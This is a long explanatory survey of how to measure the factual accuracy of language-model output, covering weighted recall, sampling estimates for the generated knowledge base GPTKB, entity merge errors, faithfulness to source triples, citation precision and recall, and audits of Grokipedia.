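Plain recall weights all facts equally, so omitting the name of Bush's school lowers the score as much as omitting his wartime post. At TREC 2003, a US government-run competition for search systems, assessors labeled facts "vital" if a good answer had to contain them and "okay" if they were merely good to have. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) automates this procedure with language models.

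Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much a serious omission or error changes ordinary scores. They took answers to 6,733 queries and had a language model either remove or falsify the most important piece of information. In an answer about Geronimo, for example, the model either deleted the fact that he was an Apache or changed it to say he was a Sioux. FActScore barely changed when the key fact was missing and fell by only about 5% to 7% when it was wrong. They propose having a language model label the vital facts so that the evaluator can score those separately. A stricter version flags any answer that omits or misstates a vital fact.

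Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use a sliding scale. A language model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the request and from 1 to 5 for its salience, meaning how central it is to the subject. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them to get a weight. Then:

Weighted recall = total weight of the facts stated ÷ total weight of all the reference facts

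Suppose that five of the 20 facts about Bush are central, with 5 on both ratings and so a weight of 2. The other 15 have 2 on both ratings, which gives a weight of 0.5. The description states four of the central facts and two of the others:

(4 × 2 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ (5 × 2 + 15 × 0.5) = 9 ÷ 17.5 = 51%

The same text has a plain recall of 30%. The weighted figure is closer to a reader's impression that the description covers the essentials. The evaluator should also list any central facts the description omits, in this case *Science, the Endless Frontier*, because they can't be read from the weighted figure.

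Jafari and colleagues report that models cover the few most important facts better than the full list. The absolute scores in the study should be treated with more caution. On biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore study, the six models had a precision of 6% to 14% and a recall of 3% to 11%. In 2023, 58% of ChatGPT's claims about those people were supported, so the new scores are more likely due to inadequate evidence than to worse models. The reference lists averaged only 11 facts per person. Jafari and colleagues also conclude that models generally have higher precision than recall, but three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact, a set of requests for long factual answers.

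Weighting the facts adds another judgement that can be wrong. A local historian and a casual reader would rate the same facts differently, and a language model's ratings may favour facts that are common in its training data, which are also the facts models are most likely to state. Publishing the ratings with both weighted and unweighted recall lets readers apply their own priorities.

### Ignorance or brevity

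A fact can be missing from a description because the model never learned it, because the model can't retrieve it with that prompt, or because it gave a shorter answer than it could have. Recall on an open-ended request doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Changes between versions of a model suggest that style has a large effect. In the June test of OpenAI's models, F1 was 0.417 for GPT-5.1 but 0.234 for its successor, GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the nine models but a recall of only 13.5%. It probably hadn't lost so much of its predecessor's knowledge, and Giordano and Razniewski attribute the drop to more conservative answering. Opus also improved with greater effort, which shows that its shorter answers left out facts it could supply.

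Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure directly what models have stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and showed each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted the fact as stored if the model correctly completed the text or answered a question in the same context. They then asked four questions about each fact without the context. For the fact that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club, two questions ask for the place and two ask for the band. A model had to get all four right to count as knowing the fact.

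GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Obscure facts were nearly as likely to be stored but harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 85% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63% of those from the least visited.

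These figures suggest that the strongest models have probably stored most of the facts they omit about entities with a Wikipedia article. The figures don't show how much of BeQu's reference the models have stored, because most of that reference comes from other websites. Also, a fact that a model can complete only when given the surrounding article is of little use to someone who wants the model to write a description from memory.

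To find out why a particular model left facts out, an evaluator can draw a random sample of them after the open request and ask about each one directly, several times and in different words. If the model answers correctly, it probably omitted the fact to be brief, and a better prompt may fix that. If it doesn't, it needs either more help recalling the fact or a document that contains it. The questions must not give away the answers, and the evaluator can include a few about invented facts to measure how often the model guesses.

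## Estimating the accuracy of a whole generated knowledge base

When an evaluator picks the entities, as in BeQu, the test covers only a small part of what a model would state. Materialization, which means writing out a model's stored knowledge at scale, covers far more. It starts with questions about one entity, continues with questions about the entities named in the answer, and so on. The result can contain 100 million triples, too many to check one by one, so researchers estimate its accuracy from a sample.

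### How materialization works

Hu and colleagues built the first version of GPTKB as follows:

1. They started from a seed entity, Vannevar Bush, and asked GPT-4o-mini for all the facts it knew about him as triples. The prompt suggested more facts for popular subjects and asked for an empty list if the model didn't know the subject.
2. They asked the model which of the objects were named entities. MIT is one, but a date or a long phrase is not.
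3. They put the new names in a queue and asked about each in turn. MIT is one step from Bush, Alan Turing is two steps away, and Kyoto is three.
4. They repeated this for ten layers, then stopped, although the queue was not empty.
5. They merged duplicates. A program joined relation names with similar meanings, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", which cut 788,000 relations to 567,000. It treated two people as the same person if they had the same birth date, very similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common.

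In early attempts without a good filter at step 2, the process drifted into translations and facts about words. In the final run, the researchers asked about 5.8 million names and got a non-empty answer for half of them. If an invented name enters the queue, the model can generate facts about it, which can lead to further inventions.

### Estimating accuracy from a sample

In a simple random sample, every triple has the same chance of selection. Suppose people check 200 triples and find 189 true, as they did for the latest version of GPTKB. The estimated accuracy is 94.5%, but a different 200 triples would probably give a slightly different figure. The textbook 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share found true and n is the number checked. Here it gives a range, known as the Wald interval, of 91.3% to 97.7%.

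Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, show that this formula fails when accuracy is close to 100%. In their example, a graph is 90% accurate, but the first 30 triples that someone checks all happen to be true. The formula then gives a range of 100% to 100%, so a reviewer who planned to stop once the margin fell below five points would stop there. They recommend the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is:

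- Centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- Margin = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

The confidence interval for accuracy is 88.7% to 100% when 30 out of 30 sampled facts are correct, and 90.4% to 96.9% when 189 out of 200 are. Marchesin and Silvello (2025) propose a Bayesian alternative to such intervals in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*.

The size of the knowledge base hardly affects the margin of error, so a random sample of 200 triples is as informative about 100 million triples as about one million. But the confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the people or the judge checking the triples make mistakes, the evaluator also has to correct for those.

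#### Several triples about one entity

Almost every triple in a simple random sample from GPTKB is about a different entity, and a reviewer has to work out what each entity is before checking the fact. Marchesin and Silvello assume that it takes 45 seconds to identify each entity and 25 seconds to check each fact, based on estimates from *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019). At those rates, checking 200 triples would take 3.9 hours if each were about a different entity, but 1.9 hours if they were about 40 entities, with five triples for each.

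The faster sample contains less information, because triples about one entity tend to be right or wrong together. If the model has confused a person with a namesake, most of the facts may be wrong at once, and if it has invented the person, all of them are false. The loss depends on the number of triples per entity, m, and on the correlation between them, ρ:

- Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
- Effective sample size = triples checked ÷ design effect

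A ρ of 0 means that errors are no more alike within an entity than between entities. A ρ of 1 means that each entity's triples are either all true or all false. The table applies the Wilson formula to the effective sample size, again with 94.5% of the triples true:

| Sample of 200 triples | ρ | Effective size | 95% interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 entities, one triple each | – | 200 | 90.4% to 96.9% | 3.9 hours |
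| 40 entities, five triples each | 0 | 200 | 90.4% to 96.9% | 1.9 hours |
| 40 entities, five triples each | 0.25 | 100 | 88.2% to 97.5% | 1.9 hours |
| 40 entities, five triples each | 0.5 | 67 | 86.2% to 97.9% | 1.9 hours |

With these times, taking five triples per entity saves work only if ρ is below about 0.26. At a ρ of 0.25, a reviewer with 3.9 hours could check 410 triples about 82 entities, which would give about as precise an estimate as 205 independent triples. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) says that independent triples take more work to check in most cases. But ρ could be high in a generated knowledge base because some entities are invented or confused with others. An evaluator can estimate ρ from a first batch before choosing a design.

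The way entities are drawn also affects what the estimate measures. Gao and colleagues' two-stage method makes an entity with 50 triples ten times as likely to be drawn as one with five, then samples a few triples from each entity drawn. The average of the entities' accuracies is then an unbiased estimate of the share of triples that are true. If every entity were equally likely to be drawn, the average would instead estimate the accuracy of a typical entity. Gao and colleagues report that their best designs reduced the work of checking by up to 60%, or up to 80% when they updated an estimate for a graph that had changed.

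Dividing the triples into groups, or strata, can save more work if accuracy differs between the groups. The evaluator estimates each group's accuracy from a sample, then averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's share of all triples.

*LLMs as Stratification Signal* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello) uses language models to predict whether triples are true, groups the triples by these predictions, and samples from the groups to estimate accuracy. This reduced costs by 11% to 54%, and the method doesn't need the predictions to be correct. Using models to review the triples is riskier. In an audit of DBpedia, *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024) found that models used as reviewers tended to overestimate the graph's accuracy.

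### Three versions of GPTKB

The share of triples judged true rose steeply between versions:

| | GPTKB 1 | GPTKB 1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True, automatic check | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
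| Plausible, automatic check | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Implausible or false, automatic check | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| True, human check | – | 75% | 94.5% |

Each automatic check used 1,000 triples. For the first version, a program searched the web for the subject and object of each triple and gave the top five extracts to Llama 3.1 70B. The model labelled the triple true if the extracts stated it, plausible if they were consistent with it but did not state it, and implausible or false if they gave evidence against it. Hu and colleagues used a similar method for version 1.5, and also checked 100 triples by hand. They found 75% true and 14% false, and could not decide the rest, mostly because parts of the triples made no sense.

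The 31% for version 1 is only the share of triples that the evidence supported. If we leave out the plausible triples and count the implausible ones as false, precision is 79% for both version 1 and version 1.5. The true accuracy of version 1 could be anywhere from 31% to 92%, a range that includes every possible value for version 1.5. The two audits therefore can't show that GPT-4.1's triples were true more often than GPT-4o-mini's, only that the evidence confirmed a larger share of them. One reason may be that GPT-4o-mini often gave wordy objects, which a short extract is unlikely to confirm in full.

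#### The audit of version 1.5

Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 triples and 100 entities from each layer of version 1.5, apart from the seed's, where they took everything. Using Llama 3.1 70B and five search extracts again, they put overall accuracy at 75%, or 80.5% with the plausible triples included. The results differed only moderately by domain:

| Subject of the triples | Judged false | Judged true | Judged plausible |
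|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 27.3% | 72.7% | 0% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 67.5% | 8.4% |
| Science | 23.8% | 70.6% | 5.6% |
| Business | 23.0% | 68.9% | 8.1% |
| Organizations | 20.0% | 72.2% | 7.8% |
| People | 19.3% | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Places | 17.5% | 75.7% | 6.8% |

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that politics has no plausible triples because the model mirrors polarized political debate. A simpler explanation is that the sample was tiny. The two percentages are exactly what 8 true and 3 false triples out of 11 would give, and a sample that small could easily contain no plausible ones by chance.

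Accuracy stayed about level from layer to layer, while the share of entities found in Wikidata fell. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge extends well into the long tail. They may be right, but a sample of 100 triples has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so it could miss a modest decline. An entity's layer also reflects its distance from Vannevar Bush, which is only a rough guide to how obscure the entity is. Comparing the accuracy of triples about entities inside and outside Wikidata would be a more direct test.

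To see what kinds of error occur, the researchers checked random triples by hand until they had 50 they could not verify as correct. In 32 of these, the subject was real but the object was wrong, though usually related to the right answer. For example, one triple gives William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he represented a different Ohio district. Another nine had subjects that were ambiguous, obscure or non-existent. The last nine had dubious relations, probably because the program had merged relations with different meanings. One of these gives a television series the "method" tt0078588, which is its number in the film database IMDb.

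The program, rather than the model, therefore probably caused about 18% of the failures. If the same share holds for the quarter of triples not judged true, the program would account for failures in four or five percent of all triples in the knowledge base.

### Checking the knowledge base against itself

Some checks need no outside reference and can cover every triple. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, so a complete knowledge base would contain both triples. In the first version, only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples had a matching triple in the other direction. In version 1.5, 16% of marriages and 23% of sibling relationships appear in both directions.

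A missing counterpart is an omission and doesn't make the original triple false. To test whether the model could supply the counterpart, Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 100 missing spouses. It named the expected person in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13% and gave a wrong answer in the rest. Some of the original triples may have been false, in which case the expected answer would be wrong.

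Other checks find contradictions and duplicates:

- **Aliases:** 112,000 subjects have an alias that is also an entity of its own, so the total number of entities is at least 2% too high.
- **Types:** In more than 4,000 family triples, a fictional character has a real relative, or the reverse. The character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* is married to Eliza Hamilton, whose own entry describes the historical woman.
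- **Values:** The relation "children" sometimes has a name as its object and sometimes a number.
- **Direction:** "Founder" looks like a symmetric relation because the program merged it with "founder of".

Duplicates can also reveal small factual differences. The first version has five entries for the river Elbe under different names. Three give its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. Unless the two figures use different definitions of length, at least one is wrong, and finding out which requires an outside source.

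Dates show how current the knowledge base is. Version 1.5 contains 2.7 million machine-readable dates, and their number drops sharply around June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends. It records 232 deaths in 2024, with fewer than 20 a month from June onwards. An evaluator can use such a drop to find the point after which job titles and similar facts are likely to be out of date. The drop does not show whether the dates are right. Unusual patterns are not always errors. For example, the peaks at 1753 and 1758 come from the books in which Linnaeus named thousands of plants and animals.

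### Merge and split errors

The first two versions used an entity's name as its identifier, which causes two kinds of error. In a merge error, different things share one entry. The triples (Europe, has major city, Munich) and (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich) both led to the same "Munich" entry, although the second refers to Steven Spielberg's 2005 film. In a split error, one thing has several entries, such as "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region".

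Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built version 2.0 to avoid both. Each entity has an identifier, a name, a one-sentence description and a list of aliases. When the name "Munich" comes up in the triple about Amalric, the program works like this:

1. It finds the five existing entries with the most similar names.
2. It gives GPT-5-mini the triple and the descriptions of those entries. The model picks one, says that none fits, or says that it is unsure.
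3. If none fits, GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity, in this case a film.
4. GPT-5-mini compares this description with those of other entries named "Munich", in case step 1 missed the right one.
5. When the program later asks GPT-5.1 for facts about the film, it includes the description so that the model doesn't describe the city.

The researchers checked 100 cases of each type by hand:

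| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merged two mentions with the same name | 98% |
| Merged two mentions with different names | 91% |
| Kept two entities with the same name apart | 100% |
| Kept an entity apart from those with similar names | 95% |

The published averages of 94.5% for merges and 97.5% for splits weight the two rows in each pair equally, regardless of how common each case is in the knowledge base. The figure in the last row is also slightly too high, because the researchers looked for duplicates only among the 20 entries with the most similar names.

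In one merge error, the program linked a triple about the mother of a 16th-century duke of Urbino to the entry for a Holy Roman Empress who lived a century later. Both women were named Eleonora Gonzaga. In a split error, a transport hub in Mexico City has two entries, "Plaza Etiopía" and "Etiopía / Plaza de la Transparencia".

Splitting one entity into several inflates counts. When the researchers identified entities by name alone, the knowledge base listed 365 members of the eurozone. Version 2.0 lists 30, still more than the actual 21, partly because it sometimes treats a country and its government as separate entities. Wrongly merging different entities harms accuracy more, because it attaches facts to the wrong entity. It also raises ρ, which makes estimates from a sample with several triples per entity more uncertain.

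The rates depend on which models make the decisions. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) ran the same procedure with smaller open models on narrow topics. Only 78% of merges were correct (range 66% to 89%), and most of the wrong merges joined related things, such as the general word for a sun god and the god Shamash. A more cautious setting raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%, but the knowledge base on ancient Babylon grew from 662 entities to 1,104, with more duplicates.

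### Why the share of true triples rose

The rise from 31% to 92.8% could reflect better models, the separation of namesakes, or changes in how the researchers labelled the triples.

The change of model seems to explain most of the rise between the first version and version 1.5. Hu and colleagues ran the first version's method with three models, on about 20,000 entities each. The web search confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 78% of GPT-4o's, which is close to the 75.5% for GPT-4.1. But the first audit left so many triples undecided that part of the difference may be due to how easy the statements were to check.

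How the triples were labelled matters much more for version 2.0. Reviewers saw the subject's description along with each triple, which was impossible for version 1.5 because it had no descriptions. In a preliminary test without descriptions, people judged 83.5% of 200 GPT-5.1 triples true. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) repeated the automatic check without descriptions, and the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%.

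| Check | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0, no description | Version 2.0, with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75% | 83.5% | 94.5% |
| Automatic | 75.5% | 80.0% | 92.8% |

The description accounts for more than half of the rise in the human check and about three quarters of the rise in the automatic one. Some of this is a real benefit, because the description distinguishes between things with the same name. A reviewer who reads that Steven Spielberg directed Munich may think of the city, and the description makes clear that the triple is about the film. But GPT-5.1 wrote both the description and the triple. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the judge, since a confident description of the subject can make a false statement about it seem better supported. The checks therefore probably underestimate accuracy without the description and may overestimate it with the description.

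The search method also changed, from giving the judge results for a fixed query in version 1.5 to letting it write its own queries in version 2.0. When three models judged version 2.0 without descriptions, they labelled between 76% and 84% of triples true, but the share they labelled false varied far more. Llama 4 Scout, using fixed queries, labelled 19.9% false and none plausible. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, labelled less than 2% false and 12% to 19% plausible. Llama's results for version 2.0 are close to the 75.5% true and 19.5% false reported for version 1.5. The apparent fall in false triples to 0.5% may therefore be due more to the change of judge than to a change in the knowledge base.

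That leaves about 4 to 9 percentage points to be explained by the newer model, cleaner relations and better-known entities. Even this is uncertain, because the ranges for the two human checks, 66% to 82% and 78% to 88%, overlap. To separate the causes, someone would have to run GPT-4.1 through the version 2.0 procedure and have the same judge check both results under the same rules.

The human figure of 94.5% also depends on who checked the triples. One researcher labelled all 200, and a second labelled 100 of them. The second judged 90% of that sample true, and the two gave the same label to 90 of the 100 triples. Accuracy should also be considered alongside the amount of output. In the preliminary test, 86.5% of GPT-5-nano's triples were true, a higher share than GPT-5.1's, but it wrote a median of only 8 triples per entity, compared with 47 for GPT-5.1.

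### Entities missing from Wikidata

A generated knowledge base is most useful where it adds something to existing ones. In a random sample of 1,000 entities from version 2.0, 36.8% were not in Wikidata. Under the open-world assumption, their absence says nothing about whether they exist, so the researchers searched the web for each:

| Result | Entities not in Wikidata |
|---|---|
| Verifiable | 90.5% |
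| Plausible | 4.9% |
| Unverifiable | 4.6% |

For example, they judged it plausible that a man named John Martin represented South Carolina in the Continental Congress, and could not verify "God and Fatherland" as the motto of the Colombian Air Force. The 4.6% corresponds to 17 entities in the sample, or about 27,000 in the whole knowledge base. The automatic check could not verify 1% of all entities in version 2.0, compared with 11% in version 1.5 and 17% in the first version.

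Most of the new entities are marginal even within GPTKB, where 62.5% of them occur only once. An entity can exist even if the facts stated about it are false, and the researchers did not publish a separate accuracy figure for triples about the new entities. Anyone who wants to add these entities to Wikidata would need that figure, and could estimate it from a sample of those triples.

### Changing the seed, the run or the model

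Hu and colleagues ran each version of GPTKB only once, from Vannevar Bush. A confidence interval for one knowledge base describes that run, and doesn't cover the differences that another run would bring. Giordano and Razniewski measured these differences on their much smaller knowledge bases about ancient Babylon, with GPT-4.1-mini as the standard model:

| What changed between runs | Variation in number of entities | Exact overlap of names | Entities with a close match |
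|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 0.33 | 58% |
| Seed entity | 10% | 0.33 | 58% |
| Randomness setting, from 0 to 1 | 8% | 0.32 | 57% |
| Model | 43% | 0.27 | 50% |
| Language of the prompt, names translated | 90% | 0.06 | 28% |

The ten seeds ranged from King Hammurabi to the goddess Tashmetum, but changing the seed made no more difference than repeating the run. The choice of Bush as the seed for GPTKB is therefore unlikely to have affected it much. The effect of language is harder to judge, because translating the names into English added noise. The Turkish run produced 412 entities, while the Italian run had reached 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours.

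The row for models includes only those that finished, so it understates the differences. Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B were still running after 96 hours. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities, including Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Teuken kept adding "mu" to a Babylonian king's name and treating each result as a new entity.

Newer models also differ greatly in how many triples they write per entity. When Giordano and colleagues had eight models write about Babylon, the number ranged from about 10 for Llama 3.3 70B to 106 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If longer lists contain more doubtful facts, two models with the same knowledge could produce knowledge bases of quite different accuracy.

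Combining runs makes the result more stable. Giordano and Razniewski kept only the entities that appeared in all of three runs, and compared them with the entities kept in the same way from three other runs. This raised the share with a close match from 58% to 75%. For their final knowledge bases, they kept the triples that appeared in at least three of ten runs. They did not measure accuracy, so we don't know how many false triples this removes. An evaluator could find out by checking a random sample of the triples that recur and another of those that appear only once.

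## Checking descriptions written from retrieved sources

A model that writes from documents or triples can depart from its sources or repeat their errors. An evaluator therefore has to check both whether the text is faithful, meaning that it follows its sources, and whether it is true.

If a model receives the triple (Vannevar Bush, place of birth, Everett) and writes that Bush was born in Everett, the text is faithful to its source and true. A faithful text can still be false if its source is wrong. Grokipedia lists Steven Pruitt, the English Wikipedia's most prolific editor, as working for a company he left more than a year ago. In *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*, the journalist Stephen Harrison traces the error to Pruitt's outdated LinkedIn profile.

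Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, gave Llama 4 Scout a triple that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. The model wrote 1620, the real year, so its text was true but unfaithful to the input. Grokipedia's article on the journalist Bill Adair has errors that are both unfaithful and false. According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the article credits him with an award from Manhattan College that he never won, a detail that seems to have no source.

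An evaluator needs only the sources the model used to check faithfulness, but needs an independent reference to check truth. A better model or prompt may prevent faithfulness errors, but a more faithful model would still have given Pruitt the wrong employer.

### Text written from triples

Faithfulness is easiest to check when the input is a short list of triples. The judge looks for each triple in the text and counts any that are missing as omissions. The judge then checks each claim in the text against the list and counts any without a matching triple as additions. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) gives these two checks to a language model as separate prompts, and the model returns 1 for an error or 0 for none on each.

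Suppose the input has three triples about Vannevar Bush: his birth in Everett, his studies at Tufts College and his essay "As We May Think". The model writes, "Vannevar Bush was born in Everett and studied at Tufts College and MIT." The text omits the essay and adds MIT. The addition is unfaithful to the input even though Bush did study at MIT. If the text gave Chelsea as his birthplace, that error would count as both an omission and an addition, because the Everett triple would be missing and the Chelsea claim would match no triple. Counting such contradictions separately is clearer.

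A single 0 or 1 for the whole text hides how many errors it contains, and a total hides what kind they are. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro count the errors in texts that models wrote from Wikidata triples. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B before and after extra training on WebNLG, a collection of triples with matching texts by human writers:

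| Errors per text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Claim that the judge could not check | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Misleading statement | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The total fell because the model almost stopped making claims that the judge could not check. But incorrect and misleading statements became more common, which matters more to a publisher.

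#### When the input is false

A model may have learned something different from what the triples state. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, tested whether this affects its writing. They took 70 sets of seven Wikidata triples about people and made two more versions of each set. In one, they replaced the entities with real ones of the same kind, which made the facts false. In the other, they used invented names. ChatGPT then turned all 210 sets into text.

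| Input | Triples stated | Left out | Contradicted | Texts with added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 of 70 |
| False | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 of 70 |
| Invented | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 of 70 |

The model contradicted the true triples most often, whereas it should have contradicted the false ones most often if its stored knowledge had overridden the input. It stated about 96% of the triples in every version. The clearest difference between versions is that it left out more of the invented facts. Additions were a larger problem and appeared in 15% of all the texts. Several claimed without basis that a spouse, child or parent had survived the person.

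Kochelka and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine newer open models, using local facts from the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rated each text's faithfulness from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.49 for true input and 4.44 for false input.

Even this small gap between true and false input may come from the judge, Kimi. On a sample that people also rated, Kimi's scores were higher than people's by 0.35 points for true input but by only 0.16 for false input. That difference of 0.19 points is about four times the gap Kimi found. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the gap grew to 0.18 points, but DeepSeek agreed much less well with people. An evaluator who used only DeepSeek could have concluded that models resist false input.

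The models also had trouble recognising the false facts. The best model correctly sorted 54% of the inputs into true, false and invented, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models need to detect a falsehood to resist it, so better-known facts might produce a larger effect. The Battle of White Mountain is one of the better-known subjects in the set. In another case, Llama 4 Scout rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born.

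Unsupported additions seem to have become much rarer. Kimi found them in less than 1% of the texts written by the two largest models. The 2023 figure was 15%, but it came from human checks on longer inputs, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

### Text written from documents

When the sources are long documents, leaving something out is no longer an error in itself, since a short description can't include everything in 20 web pages. The evaluator can instead check whether the citations support the text:

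- Citation recall = statements that their cited pages fully support ÷ all statements that need a source
- Citation precision = citations that help to support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose a model writes five statements about Bush and cites six pages, A to F:

| Statement | Pages cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in Everett | A | A supports it |
| He studied at Tufts and developed the differential analyzer | B, C | Each page supports half |
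| He headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development | D, E | D supports it, E does not mention him |
| He published "As We May Think" in 1945 | None | No support |
| He received the Enrico Fermi Award | F | F does not mention the award |

The cited pages fully support the first three statements, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Pages A, B, C and D are useful, so citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. A stricter rule counts a citation only if the page supports the whole statement by itself. Precision is then 2/6, or 33%, so evaluators need to state which rule they use.

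Despite its name, citation recall doesn't show how many facts the description leaves out, and neither score measures truth. The statement about the essay is true but lowers recall because it has no citation. A page with the wrong birthplace would raise both scores if the model copied the error and cited the page.

Some citations can't support their statements because the cited page is older than the event. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist cites a 2017 ranking of rock songs for her father's death in May 2021. The statement may well be true despite the bad citation. A program could catch such cases by comparing the date of the page with the date of the event.

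#### STORM

STORM is a research system for writing Wikipedia-style articles from web pages. Shao, Jiang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles from Scratch with Large Language Models*. Most of its work happens before the writing:

1. The system reads existing articles on similar subjects to find the perspectives that an article should cover.
2. For each perspective, one model plays a writer who asks questions, and another answers them from web searches.
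3. The system turns these conversations into an outline.
4. It writes the article section by section, with citations to the pages it found.

The researchers tested STORM on recent Wikipedia articles so that the language model could not have memorised them. Experienced Wikipedia editors compared its articles with those of a simpler system that also used retrieval and an outline. The share they judged well organised was 25 percentage points higher for STORM, and the share they judged to have broad coverage was 10 points higher.

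The editors also found that the articles repeated bias from their web sources and linked unrelated facts. Citation scores can miss both faults, because a biased page supports a sentence that repeats its bias, and two unrelated facts can each have a good source.

#### Current benchmarks

Google DeepMind introduced FACTS Grounding in 2024 with 1,719 examples. Each gives a model a document and a request about it. Judges first decide whether the response adequately addresses the request, so that a model can't pass by writing almost nothing. They then decide whether the document supports everything in the response. The best model in December 2024 scored 83.6%. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%. The test had changed, so the lower score doesn't mean models got worse.

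One unsupported claim is enough to fail a response, so a score of 76% is compatible with more than 90% of claims being supported. For example, if a response has 20 claims and each has an independent 98.6% chance of being grounded, all 20 will be grounded about 76% of the time.

Vectara, a company that sells search software, tests models' summaries of articles that it keeps private. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post, gives error rates from March 2026 of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have come out since these tests. Both benchmarks supply the right document, but a model writing an encyclopedia article has to find its own sources and decide which to trust.

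### Grokipedia and its sources

Grokipedia is the most prominent encyclopedia written by a language model using outside sources. According to Musk, as reported in the European Digital Media Observatory's *Elon Musk's latest move*, xAI's model Grok goes through Wikipedia's top million articles, searches the rest of the internet, corrects mistakes and adds context. The site opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles and had more than six million by mid-January 2026. It stopped updating in the spring and resumed in late September, according to Adair, so the date of each study matters.

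For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia between 28 and 30 October 2025. They found that 56% of the articles had a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these were very close to the originals. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text. For example, one on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

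The researchers then compared citations, using the ratings that Wikipedia's editors give to frequently discussed sources:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The last row exaggerates the difference because Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources, so it had more chances to include a bad one. The ratings also reflect Wikipedia's own rules, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a company linked to Wikipedia. But Wikipedia also did better on ratings from outside Wikipedia, with 27.4% of its citations going to higher-scoring sites, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

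A poor source can still be right about a particular fact, so these figures don't give an error rate. But relying on poor sources does make faithful errors like Pruitt's more likely. In his review *Grokipedia*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger traced several mistakes in the first version of Grokipedia to bad sources.

Later versions of Grokipedia may differ. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, found that its articles on 1,394 politicians shrank from an average of about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2, which was online by November 2025. The citations in those articles have probably changed too.

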